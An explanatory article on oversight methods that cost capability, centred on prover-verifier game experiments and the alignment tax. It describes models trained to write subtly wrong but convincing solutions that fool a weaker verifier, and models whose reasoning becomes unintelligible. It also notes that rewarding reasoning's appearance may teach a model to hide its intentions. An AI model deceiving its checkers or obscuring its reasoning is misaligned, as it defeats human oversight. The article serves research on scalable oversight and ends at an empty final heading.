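# Oversight methods that lower AI performance: the legibility tax and other capability costs

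## What it means for oversight to cost capability

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it does and correcting it when it goes wrong. Some methods that make checking easier also make the system worse at its task, and researchers often call this loss a tax. The *legibility tax*, for instance, is the accuracy a model loses when developers train it to write solutions that are both correct and easy to check, rather than training it for correctness alone.

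School mathematics gives a simple example. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. How old is the father? OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes an answer from a model trained to write checkable solutions. The model multiplies Aliya's age by 3 to get 9 for Shawna, then multiplies that by 5 to get 45 for the father. It spells out every step, so a child could find any mistake. OpenAI also trained a model on problems of this kind only to get the right answer. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that this model came to solve each problem in several ways within one long text, and that late in training the text was largely unintelligible even though the answer was still correct. The difference between the models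 hardly matters on a problem this easy, but over a whole test the model with the unreadable working is right more often. The checkable model made only about half the gain in accuracy.

### How training shapes what a model writes

A language model gets most of its abilities from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict a huge body of existing text. Developers then adjust it for particular purposes. The most relevant method here is *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called the *reward*, and training changes the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more probable. The reward can come from a program that compares the final answer with an answer key, from a person, or from another model that has learned to predict what people would approve of.

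If the program checks only the final answer, a clear derivation that ends in 45 and a page of gibberish that ends in 45 get the same reward. Gibberish isn't rewarded for being gibberish, but if a habit that makes the reasoning unreadable also raises the share of right answers, training will strengthen that habit. In OpenAI's case, only a weak penalty for drifting away from the starting model counteracted this.

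A model's *reasoning trace*, also called its chain of thought, is the text it writes while working towards an answer. Writing a trace tends to make a model more accurate, so it is useful to the model as well as to the reader. In OpenAI's experiment, the model used the same text to work out its answer and to present the finished solution to the checker. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that combining these uses may have limited the model's accuracy.

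In such an experiment, a model called the *prover* writes solutions, and a model or program called the *verifier*, which is usually weaker, judges them. The verifier can reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one. *Legibility* is how easily a person or a weaker model can tell whether an output is correct. *Checkability* is a version of legibility that developers can train for by using the verifier's verdict in the reward. It requires that a given verifier accepts correct solutions and that nobody can fool it into accepting wrong ones.

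Whether an oversight method lowers capability depends on the *baseline*, the comparison model that represents what the model would have been like without the method. OpenAI's checkable model was substantially more accurate than the model it started from, so the training was an improvement over that baseline. But it was less accurate than the *correctness-only baseline*, a model trained from the same starting point and rewarded only for right answers. The legibility tax is the gap in accuracy between those two trained models.

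Other studies need different baselines. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which studies how much less useful safety training makes models for users in different languages, compares each model with a version that has had no safety training. Without that comparison, poor answers in a language the model was never good at could be wrongly blamed on safety training.

### Why the form of an output matters

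Oversight is fairly easy when the overseer knows more than the system. A teacher who can do the sum can tell that an answer of 45 is right without seeing the working. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined *scalable oversight* as the harder problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the skills in question. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also cites an older definition from Amodei and colleagues (2016), who described the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight in training. Under either definition, overseers can't check all of the work.

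An overseer who could not have produced an answer has to judge it from what the AI wrote. Many proposals for scalable oversight therefore rest on the hypothesis that recognising good work is easier than producing it. This is plausible for a lot of work (a completed sudoku takes a minute to check and may have taken an hour to solve), but only when the work is laid out so that errors show. Kirchner and colleagues imagine a superhuman system that writes very efficient list-sorting code, so terse that a reviewer would struggle to tell whether it is correct. Even if the code were excellent, the reviewer would have to take that on trust, which oversight is meant to avoid.

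Experiments with judges also show that an overseer can have access to an argument and still go wrong because of how an adviser presents it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews several experiments in which a judge hears from a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. These judges were less accurate than judges who heard two debaters argue against each other. When the advisers were people, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

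Researchers have proposed several ways to help a weaker overseer supervise a stronger AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions giving the overseer more computing power and having several highly capable systems debate one another, but warns that both might fail to scale to superhuman systems. Another approach is to train the stronger system to write in a form that the overseer can follow. This places an extra demand on the stronger system, which can reduce its capability.

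Legibility is narrower than understanding, since a reader may be able to confirm that a proof is valid without knowing how its author found it. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* draws a related distinction between verifying an output and verifying the process that produced it, and treats much of the alignment problem as coping when people can rely less on checking outputs. People may already be in that position with AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing agents' outputs does not reliably catch their errors and that people need to supervise them while they run. Some oversight methods therefore aim to make reasoning traces readable, which can itself lower performance even when the final answer is trivial to check.

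### The alignment tax

The term "tax" comes from a broader argument about whether safe AI must take more resources to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) that building an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) would foreseeably take longer than building an unaligned one, because alignment requires extra code and testing and rules out doing everything the fastest way. An AGI is a system with abilities at least as broad as a person's, and aligning it means getting it to pursue what people want.

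The computer scientist Paul Christiano popularised the phrase "alignment tax" in a talk at the EA Global conference in San Francisco in August 2019, the earliest use that Wiktionary records. He credited Yudkowsky with the idea, but while Yudkowsky wrote about time, Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent. He called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Later writers use the term in both senses, to cover any performance lost and any extra development effort or time needed in making an AI system aligned.

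Contributors to LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, expect the alignment tax to fall between two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning a system and has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, leaving a choice between unaligned AI and no benefit from AI.

Christiano distinguished two responses. The first is to pay the tax, which means that companies and governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* explains that this could mean persuading individual developers or helping groups of them coordinate so that they can all pay. The second is to reduce the tax, either by speeding up work on kinds of AI that people already know how to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. Researchers who expect developers to pay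 will look for the most reliable method, almost regardless of the tax, while those who doubt it will try to lower the tax on a tolerable method.

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, sorted the costs into types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022).

An aligned model has a *performance tax* on a capability if it performs worse on that capability than the unaligned model does. Leike's example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that early versions did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team then mixed some of the original pretraining into the new training, an example of Christiano's second response. This greatly reduced the losses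 without making the model less popular with raters.

A *development tax* is the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. Leike made what he called a rough guess that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3.

A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned enough to release. For GPT-3, collecting data, training and evaluation took OpenAI about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, the company could get a pretty good model in three months because it could reuse much of the data and code.

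Whether lower performance, higher cost or a later date hurts a safe system most depends on the competition. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked whether safe systems could match their rivals on all three. He argued that when the first project to reach some threshold wins everything, a system that is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. When AI takes over the economy gradually, dates hardly matter, and cost and performance decide which systems win.

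The cases that follow mainly concern performance taxes, which are the easiest to measure, though each measurement applies only to a particular capability and model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested models whose strength of alignment could be adjusted. At the strong setting, one model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) fell from 82.2% to 65.5% on a standard set of school mathematics problems, while its score on a truthfulness test rose from 56.4 to 61.1. A different model of about the same size lost only 2.3 points on the mathematics problems. The paper describes the loss of reasoning ability as slight, which seems fair for the second model but not for the first.

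The tax can even be negative. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues tested models on short programming tasks with and without a prompt that steered them towards being helpful, honest and harmless. Small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models of 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. A loss measured on a small model may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on a large one. Leike also suggested expressing such losses as the extra computing power needed to make up for them.

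### Two opposed claims about costly methods

Suppose a method does lower performance. People can draw opposite conclusions about whether it is worth researching.

One claim is that oversight methods that lower AI performance are safer to research because they contribute less to capabilities. Safety research sometimes helps make AI systems more capable in general, an effect known as *capability spillover*. InstructGPT is a possible example: according to Leike, human evaluators on average significantly preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so a technique for aligning models also made a much better product. A method that makes models worse at their tasks would seem not to give developers this benefit. On this view, researchers can work on it and publish the results with less worry about speeding up the arrival of more powerful systems.

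The opposing claim is that oversight methods that lower performance achieve nothing because no developer adopts them. Leike argues that customers who care about the affected capability can move to a competitor whose model is less aligned but performs better on it. In a market where switching is easy, even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. But a system that does alignment research doesn't have to compete for customers, so he thinks a tenfold or even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable there, depending on how much work the system has to do.

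These claims lead to opposite advice, but both could be true, in which case research on costly methods would be harmless but pointless. Both could also be false if a developer accepted the lost accuracy because it needed outputs that its staff could check, and then used what it learned to build a stronger model.

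## Training solutions that a weak model can check

The finding that a checkable model gained only about half as much accuracy comes from one experiment, which Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published in July 2024. They trained a strong model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model could judge, then tested whether people could judge them too.

### A game between a prover and a verifier

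Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) devised the game behind the method in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. A verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question after receiving one message from a more powerful prover. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting a "yes", whatever the truth is. The prover therefore gains by helping when the true answer is yes and by deceiving when it is no, so the verifier does well only if it learns to rely on evidence that a prover can't fake.

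In one of Anil and colleagues' tasks, the verifier must decide whether a small grid of coloured squares contains a blue plus sign. It can look at only part of the grid, so it relies on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, the prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise it sent the position of the most convincing patch it could find, which the verifier checked and rejected. They also trained another verifier alongside a prover that only ever helped. When they later optimised a prover to fool this verifier, the verifier's precision (the share of its "yes" verdicts that are right) was zero. The verifier from the game scored at least 99% on the same tests.

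The order of play determines whether the game works. It works when the verifier commits to a way of checking before the prover chooses a strategy and before seeing the questions. The prover's best reply is then to supply real evidence wherever it exists. Game theorists call the resulting stable point a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader chooses its best strategy knowing that the follower will make its best reply. If the prover has to commit first instead, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information, because the verifier would use any information against it. If the verifier sees the question before choosing how to check, it can settle on the right answer and ignore the prover.

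### What counts as checkable

Kirchner and colleagues extended the game from yes-or-no questions to problems with many possible answers. Write *x* for a problem and *z* for a proposed solution, including both the working and the final answer. A solution is correct if its final answer matches the answer key. The verifier gives it a score *v*(*x*, *z*) between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely it is to be correct. A helpful prover *h* is checkable by that verifier if two conditions hold:

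- *Completeness*: for every problem *x*, the solution *h*(*x*) is correct and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
- *Soundness*: for every problem *x* and every prover *s* in the same family of models, if *s*(*x*) is incorrect then *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0.

This version of completeness is stricter than the usual one because the prover must get every problem right as well as convince the verifier. Kim and Lee (2026) consider this unnatural in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, since a model can easily get some problems wrong while giving checkable solutions to others. They require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct.

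The soundness condition covers only provers of the same family because Kirchner and colleagues wanted to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size and training, rather than whether it could withstand every conceivable adversary.

Real models can't meet either condition perfectly, so the experiment used looser versions. The helpful prover should usually be right. The verifier should accept most of that prover's correct solutions and rarely accept wrong solutions from provers that have had limited training in fooling it.

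### The theorem and its assumptions

A single model plays the prover in two roles. In the *helpful* role it is trained to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the *sneaky* role, incorrect ones that do. Let *v* be the verifier's score for a solution, and let *q* be 1 if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. The theory allows any reward *r*(*v*, *q*) that is higher for every solution that suits the role than for any that doesn't, and that increases with *v* among solutions that suit the role. The verifier receives a penalty whenever its score differs from the truth, averaged equally over helpful and sneaky solutions.

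Theorem 1 assumes that a prover can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. Under that assumption, a verifier and a helpful prover satisfy completeness and soundness if and only if, together with some sneaky prover, they form a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier leads.

If both conditions hold, the players are in equilibrium. The helpful prover already gets the highest possible reward, no wrong solution can score above zero, and the verifier makes no errors, so no player gains by changing. To prove the converse, suppose that the verifier gives some wrong solution to one problem a score above zero. The sneaky prover could switch to that solution on that problem, without changing its other outputs, and get a higher reward, so the players weren't in equilibrium.

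A language model can't generally do this. Training it to answer one problem differently tends to change its answers to others too. It also samples its text at random, and it can produce only a small fraction of all possible mappings. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge these mismatches, and add that training isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium efficiently, even if one exists.

The proof also assumes that the verifier makes no errors at equilibrium. Kim and Lee, whose proof uses similar reasoning, state that such a verifier exists, "namely, a perfect classifier", but a model that researchers chose for its weakness is unlikely to be one.

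Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found another problem with the 2021 version of the result, which assumes a verifier that never accepts a false claim. They allowed the verifier to act at random and make some errors, and then constructed a case with four possible inputs in which reaching equilibrium was neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid way of checking. The problem arises because the verifier minimises its average penalty. If one input is much more common than the rest, the verifier can lower that average by getting the common input right at the expense of the others, whereas soundness has to hold for every input. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier also minimises an average. Their theorem is a reason to try the training, but it guarantees little about the resulting models.

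### How the training works

The team alternated between two phases for several rounds. They first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the prover against that verifier by reinforcement learning, assigning the prover one of the roles at random each time. For the sneaky role, they prompted it to include a subtle flaw that would change the answer, without pointing it out.

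Solutions from each round's prover went into the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that had worked once was less likely to work again and the prover had to find a different one. Both models returned to their starting state each round, and only the collected solutions carried over.

OpenAI published some sneaky answers to the problem about Shawna's father. In round 1 the prover worked correctly until the last step and then multiplied 5 by 9 to get 36. In round 3 it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The round 3 mistake is harder to spot because all the arithmetic is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find it.

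The reward that worked best is *Signed Relative Convincingness* (SRC). For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions in one role, and the verifier scores them. Unlike the scores in the theory, these can be any positive or negative number. SRC then subtracts the batch's average score from each one.

Any solution at or below the average gets a reward of −1, whether or not it is correct. For a solution above the average, the reward is its margin over the average if it suits the role, and minus that margin if it doesn't.

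Suppose a batch contains four solutions with an average score of 1 (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| B, incorrect | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, correct | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| D, incorrect | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, C is correct but gets −1, while B is wrong but more convincing and gets −0.5. The reward ranks being convincing above fitting the role, which breaks the first of the theorem's two requirements. This also suggests one way checkability training could lower accuracy, since the prover gets no credit for a correct answer that doesn't convince the verifier.

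The team also tried a reward that follows the theorem much more closely. *Correctness-Gated Convincingness* (CGC) gives a solution its full score if it suits the role and a fixed penalty of −2 if it doesn't. In the helpful role, C would earn 0.5 and B would get −2. Training went worse with CGC. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics.

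They tested this by training a very small model to guess which role had produced a solution. With SRC, it guessed almost perfectly by the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last. With CGC, the roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout.

### Models, problems and human judges

The prover and the verifier were both GPT-4 family models that OpenAI had lightly trained on mathematical text, including some of the benchmark's training problems. In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. The problems were grade-school word problems with known answers, plus 100,000 more the team generated with ChatGPT. The prover and the verifier trained on separate halves of these problems.

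To measure how legible solutions were to people, the team asked 75 contractors to judge whether they were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. One example task is to find the total weight of a container of coloured animals. The solution has the right total, 260 pounds, but includes the statement "the pink frog is a green toad". The team told contractors to be lenient about language and concentrate on the mathematics.

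Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each model, so a contractor who guessed would score about 50%. The team left out problems for which a model produced only correct or only incorrect solutions, and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. This left 15,983 judgments.

The time limit is meant to imitate the difficulty of overseeing a system that is better than its overseer. The imitation is rough, because most adults could solve these problems themselves in a few minutes, which they could not do with work beyond their ability.

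### What happened to accuracy and legibility

Training for correctness alone made solutions hard to judge. Contractors became slower and less accurate at checking solutions as this training went on, and OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The decline was steepest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a check would be most useful.

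Over successive rounds of checkability training, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the starting model's, so the training preserved the model's original legibility but didn't improve it.

Kim and Lee report final accuracies of 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the correctness-only baseline, a legibility tax of 20 percentage points. If the checkable model gained half as much accuracy as the baseline, the starting model must have been right about 40% of the time.

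Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training solutions to be legible to a small model also made them more legible to people, since the reward used no human judgments. This may be the paper's most encouraging result, because if it holds more widely, developers could train for legibility without paying people to read large numbers of solutions.

### How weak the verifier can be

Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced provers whose solutions were inaccurate and hard to read. One of these provers answered the question about Shawna's father by repeatedly proposing to define "useful notations", and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars.

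When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were poorly legible, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that is very similar to it. They also think a tiny verifier may be unable to check the work. But they didn't tune the training separately for each size, so better settings might widen the range of verifier sizes that work.

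This makes the method harder to apply to stronger systems. A developer can't just take the weakest or strongest model available, and the experiment doesn't show how to find a suitable gap for other kinds of tasks.

### The three models that the training produces

Checkability training produces a verifier, a helpful prover and a sneaky prover, and all of them have possible uses. (Whether the first two also help developers build more capable systems is a separate question.)

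Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training new provers solely to fool them, using three different rewards. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three attacks after the initial round, at least for the 8,000 training steps the team allowed. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4. The team calls these tests far from complete, and they didn't try attacks that exploit access to the verifier's internals.

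The sneaky prover's mistakes became more subtle, shrinking to one spot in otherwise reasonable work. When GPT-4 graded small portions of its solutions, the average portion scored higher in later rounds, but the worst still scored very low. Contractors also became worse at spotting these flawed solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such a prover to create practice material for models that criticise other models' work. Hammond and Adam-Day are more wary of this kind of training, because a powerful model that learns to mislead a weaker one might also become better at manipulating people.

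The evidence about contractors and sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot with a flawed design, as do the human data on equal-sized verifiers. Only ten people took part, and they judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. Tiredness could explain the decline, but practice can't, because it should have made them better at spotting later mistakes.

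In a variant without roles, the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. This made verifiers somewhat harder to fool but didn't make solutions noticeably easier for people to judge. The helpful and sneaky roles might therefore be important for making solutions legible to people, but the pilot had only ten judges, too few to settle the question.

### Why the measured cost may be too high

Kirchner and colleagues say their estimate of the trade-off may be "overly pessimistic", mainly because the prover's working also had to serve as its finished solution. They propose having a separate model write the finished version. Kim and Lee suspect that the lack of reasoning before the finished solution was another main cause of the tax.

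Some of the lost accuracy may also come from using one model for both roles. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, potentially because the same model was learning to give wrong answers in its sneaky role. If so, that part of the loss was caused by the training setup rather than by writing clearly.

The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. If the team had stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were easier to read, the gap would have been smaller. The team knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

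The result may also not apply to other kinds of problems, because the team used only one collection of fairly easy problems with quite standard solutions. On a harder subject, the legibility tax might be larger because there is more room for efficient but unreadable reasoning, or it might disappear because careful working improves accuracy enough to offset it.

The method also needs training problems with known answers. This is awkward for a technique meant to help people oversee systems that know more than they do, since the most important questions may be ones nobody knows the answer to. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be legible on problems with known answers would stay legible on others, but they didn't test this. The method is also unsuited to tasks where people can't explain their reasons, such as recognising a face.

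### Later evidence

The experiment dates from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of it on a frontier model. Its original scale is also unclear, because OpenAI didn't disclose the models' sizes.

The closest thing to a replication is a small experiment that Kim and Lee ran as a comparison for their own method. Their prover was Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and their verifier started from a model with 1.5 billion. The prover initially solved 9.6% of a version of the same kind of problems. Training for correctness alone raised this to 57.0%. Checkability training raised it to 22.3%, a gain about a quarter as large.

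That tax is larger than OpenAI's, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Kim and Lee changed the training algorithm and the reward, gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, and stopped in round 4 when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. Their verifier was also much closer in size to the prover than OpenAI's was, and they didn't test legibility on people. The result makes it more likely that the tax is real for this type of training, but it provides little evidence about how large the tax would be elsewhere.

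Hammond and Adam-Day trained stronger models in a related way, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The task was to decide whether a Python program met its specification, and half of the programs contained a subtle bug. Verifiers that interacted with provers were modestly more accurate than a verifier trained alone, by around 11% with the best methods. But the study didn't compare a prover trained to be checkable with one trained only to be correct, so it doesn't measure the legibility tax.

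*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports a test with more recent models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a deliberately wrong answer to graduate-level science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the defence. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. This rose to 18 of 198 when the prompt also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence and that the verifier was a smaller model. Both rates are fairly low, but Sonnet was only following a prompt. OpenAI's sneaky prover was a much harder test because it had thousands of training steps in which to discover what its verifier would accept.

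Some evidence also suggests that more accurate models are naturally less legible to weaker ones. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They gave two small models progressively longer parts of each trace and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. Traces from more accurate models tended to help less (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate but ranked second to last for how much its traces helped.

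The correlation is weak, however, and comes from comparing models that differ in many other ways. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the four most accurate models, and its traces helped the small models the most. Roytburg and colleagues didn't train any model to be more legible, so we can't tell from their results how much accuracy Kimi or any other model would lose from such training.

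## Using one model to solve and another to explain

If OpenAI's prover lost accuracy because it had to find an answer and present it clearly in the same text, developers could avoid the loss by giving the two jobs to different models. They would train a *solver* only to get answers right, then train a *translator* to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker verifier can check. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this in 2024 but didn't try it. Kim and Lee at KAIST built a small version in February 2026 and reported almost no loss of accuracy.

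Kirchner and colleagues also had a safety reason for using a separate translator. If developers reward a model for how its reasoning looks, it may learn to hide its intentions. With a translator to explain the solution, developers don't have to reward the solver for that.

### Separating correctness from checkability

Kim and Lee call a prover checkable if some verifier satisfies both completeness and soundness. Their looser version of completeness applies only to problems that the prover gets right, so correctness is a separate condition. Even a model that got every problem wrong would therefore be checkable, provided that a sound verifier existed to reject its solutions. This lets Kim and Lee leave accuracy entirely to the solver.

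Their soundness condition requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution that anyone could write. OpenAI's was less demanding and covered only provers from the same family of models.

Kim and Lee freeze the solver once it has finished training. The translator receives a problem and the solver's solution, then writes a new solution that should end in the same answer (*answer preservation*). Kim and Lee call this property faithfulness, but researchers usually use that word for how well a reasoning trace reflects what produced the answer.

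### The decoupled game

Kim and Lee call their method a *decoupled prover-verifier game*. A single translator model tries to write convincing solutions in two roles. In the *answer-preserving* role, the solution should reach the solver's answer. In the *sneaky* role, it should reach a wrong answer. The translator receives the correct answer in the sneaky role, so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem.

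The verifier receives only the problem and the finished solution, and it has to judge whether the answer is correct, not whether it matches the solver's. So when the solver is wrong, the translator has to justify a wrong answer even in its answer-preserving role, and the verifier has to learn to reject that justification.

Kim and Lee prove a theorem much like OpenAI's. They prove that the verifier and translator, together with some sneaky translator, form a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier leads if and only if the translator preserves the solver's answers and both completeness and soundness hold.

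Most of the proof follows OpenAI's, but it also has to cover problems that the solver gets wrong. On those, a sound verifier gives a score of 0 to every solution that has the solver's answer, so the translator can't gain by writing better. The proof must also show that the translator preserves answers at equilibrium. If the translator had changed the solver's answer on some problem, it could get a higher reward by changing it back.

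This proof assumes the same idealised players as OpenAI's. It also doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy, because a translator paired with a very inaccurate solver could meet all three conditions.

### The experiment

Kim and Lee started with the same models as in their version of the ordinary game, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They split 16,000 grade-school math problems, half for the verifier and half for the solver and translator. They first trained the solver for correctness alone, then collected 16 of its solutions to each problem.

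Eight rounds of training followed, much as in OpenAI's experiment, except that the verifier's training data gave the most weight to solutions from recent rounds.

Kim and Lee measured accuracy on 1,024 test problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver alone | 57.0% |
| Trained solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game | 22.3% |

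Adding the translator lowered the score by 0.1 percentage points, about one problem on the test. On the same measure, the ordinary game lowered it by almost 35 points, though the comparison may not be fair.

The translator preserved the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, changing only about two answers. Kim and Lee's prompt almost guarantees this result, because it gives the translator the solver's final answer and tells it to finish with that answer. A translator that reliably copies the answer will match the solver's accuracy however badly it explains the solution. The experiment needed to show that the rewritten solutions are easier to check, but there is little evidence that they are.

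Kim and Lee didn't test legibility on people. They report that the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. They also found that translations generally became shorter and better structured over the rounds. In a preliminary test with a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier, they saw only limited improvement.

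### A translation that leaves out a step

One of the paper's examples gives a reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver has to find the total. The untrained solver answered 126, which is only today's number. After training, the solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and correctly answered 168.

In round 0, before any checkability training, the translator turned this into five wordy steps that included the addition. By round 8 it used only two steps. It stated that people borrowed 42 books yesterday, calculated 126 for today, and then gave the answer, 168, without showing the addition. Kim and Lee present this version as an improvement because it is much shorter and more direct.

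The sneaky translator's round 8 solution has the same two steps as the correct solution, 42 and then 126, and differs only in its final answer, which is 126. To choose between them, a reader has to return to the question, notice the words "in total" and do the addition that both solutions leave out.

In this case, the solver's own solution was arguably easier to check than the translation. One example doesn't show how often translations skip steps, and the step skipped here, adding 42 to 126, is easy. But the reward does not specifically discourage skipping steps if the translation still convinces the verifier. On a harder problem, the missing step could be the one a reader most needs to see.

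This also means that the experiment didn't test the translator on the kind of text that made one seem necessary. OpenAI's model trained only for correctness ended up writing largely unintelligible solutions, whereas Kim and Lee's trained solver still wrote clearly, at least in the published example. If a translator couldn't follow the solver's working, it would have to construct its own argument for the answer, which might be nearly as hard as solving the problem. Harder problems would make a better test. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) had already noted that frontier models did so well on the standard collection of grade-school problems that it no longer distinguished between them.

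The split has drawbacks even when accuracy doesn't fall. Developers have to train a translator and a series of verifiers, and the system has to write two texts for every question. Kim and Lee allowed each text up to 2,048 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. In Leike's terms, they replaced a performance tax with a development tax and some extra computing.

A second model may not be needed. A single model could reason freely in a scratch space and then write a clean solution, with the checkability reward applied only to the solution. Kim and Lee list this as future work. If this removed most of the tax, the benefit would come from letting the model think first, and developers wouldn't need a separate translator.

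### When the solver is wrong

The trained solver got 43% of the test problems wrong. The translator can't lower this error rate, because it is meant to keep the solver's answer. It therefore matters whether the translator's explanation makes a mistake easier or harder to notice, which depends partly on the reward.

For each solver solution, the translator writes four versions in the same role and the verifier scores them. Kim and Lee rescale the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1. In the answer-preserving role, a version gets −2 if it changes the solver's answer or scores at or below the average. Any other version gets its rescaled score if the solver was right, and minus that score if the solver was wrong.

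Suppose that all four versions keep the solver's answer (the scores are invented for illustration):

| Version | Rescaled score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| C | −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| D | −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

The change of sign is presumably meant to discourage convincing arguments for wrong answers, but it is too weak to do that consistently. With only four versions, a rescaled score is always below 2. The highest possible score occurs when one version scores high and the other three tie at a lower score. The high score is then rescaled to about 1.73, or 1.5 under the other common formula for standard deviation. So when the solver is wrong, a version that convinces the verifier more than average always gets a better reward than one that convinces it less than average.

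The training algorithm compares each version's reward with the average of the other three. In the example with a wrong solver, B is 1.33 above that average, A is 0.14 above, and C and D are each 0.74 below. Training would therefore make C and D, the two unconvincing versions, less likely, favouring a moderately persuasive case for the wrong answer over a weak one. It wouldn't push the translator to be as convincing as possible, since B does better than A.

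A translator that noticed and corrected the solver's mistake would get −2, the same as for the least convincing defence of the mistake. It also doesn't have the answer key in this role, so unless it spots the error itself, it will probably write up a wrong solution in the same persuasive style as a right one.

According to the theorem, none of this should matter at equilibrium. A sound verifier gives every wrong solution a score of 0, so no defense of a wrong answer is more convincing than any other. The verifier's rejection would also warn the reader that the solver had failed.

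But the real verifier is a small model that makes mistakes, and the value of the arrangement depends on how many. If it accepted one in ten of the translator's wrong solutions, about 4% of the system's answers would be wrong and approved. Kim and Lee report the system's accuracy but not this rate, which matters more to anyone relying on the verifier. A machine-checkable proof would avoid the need for a fallible verifier, at least for work that people can state formally.

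### Checking an answer and overseeing a process

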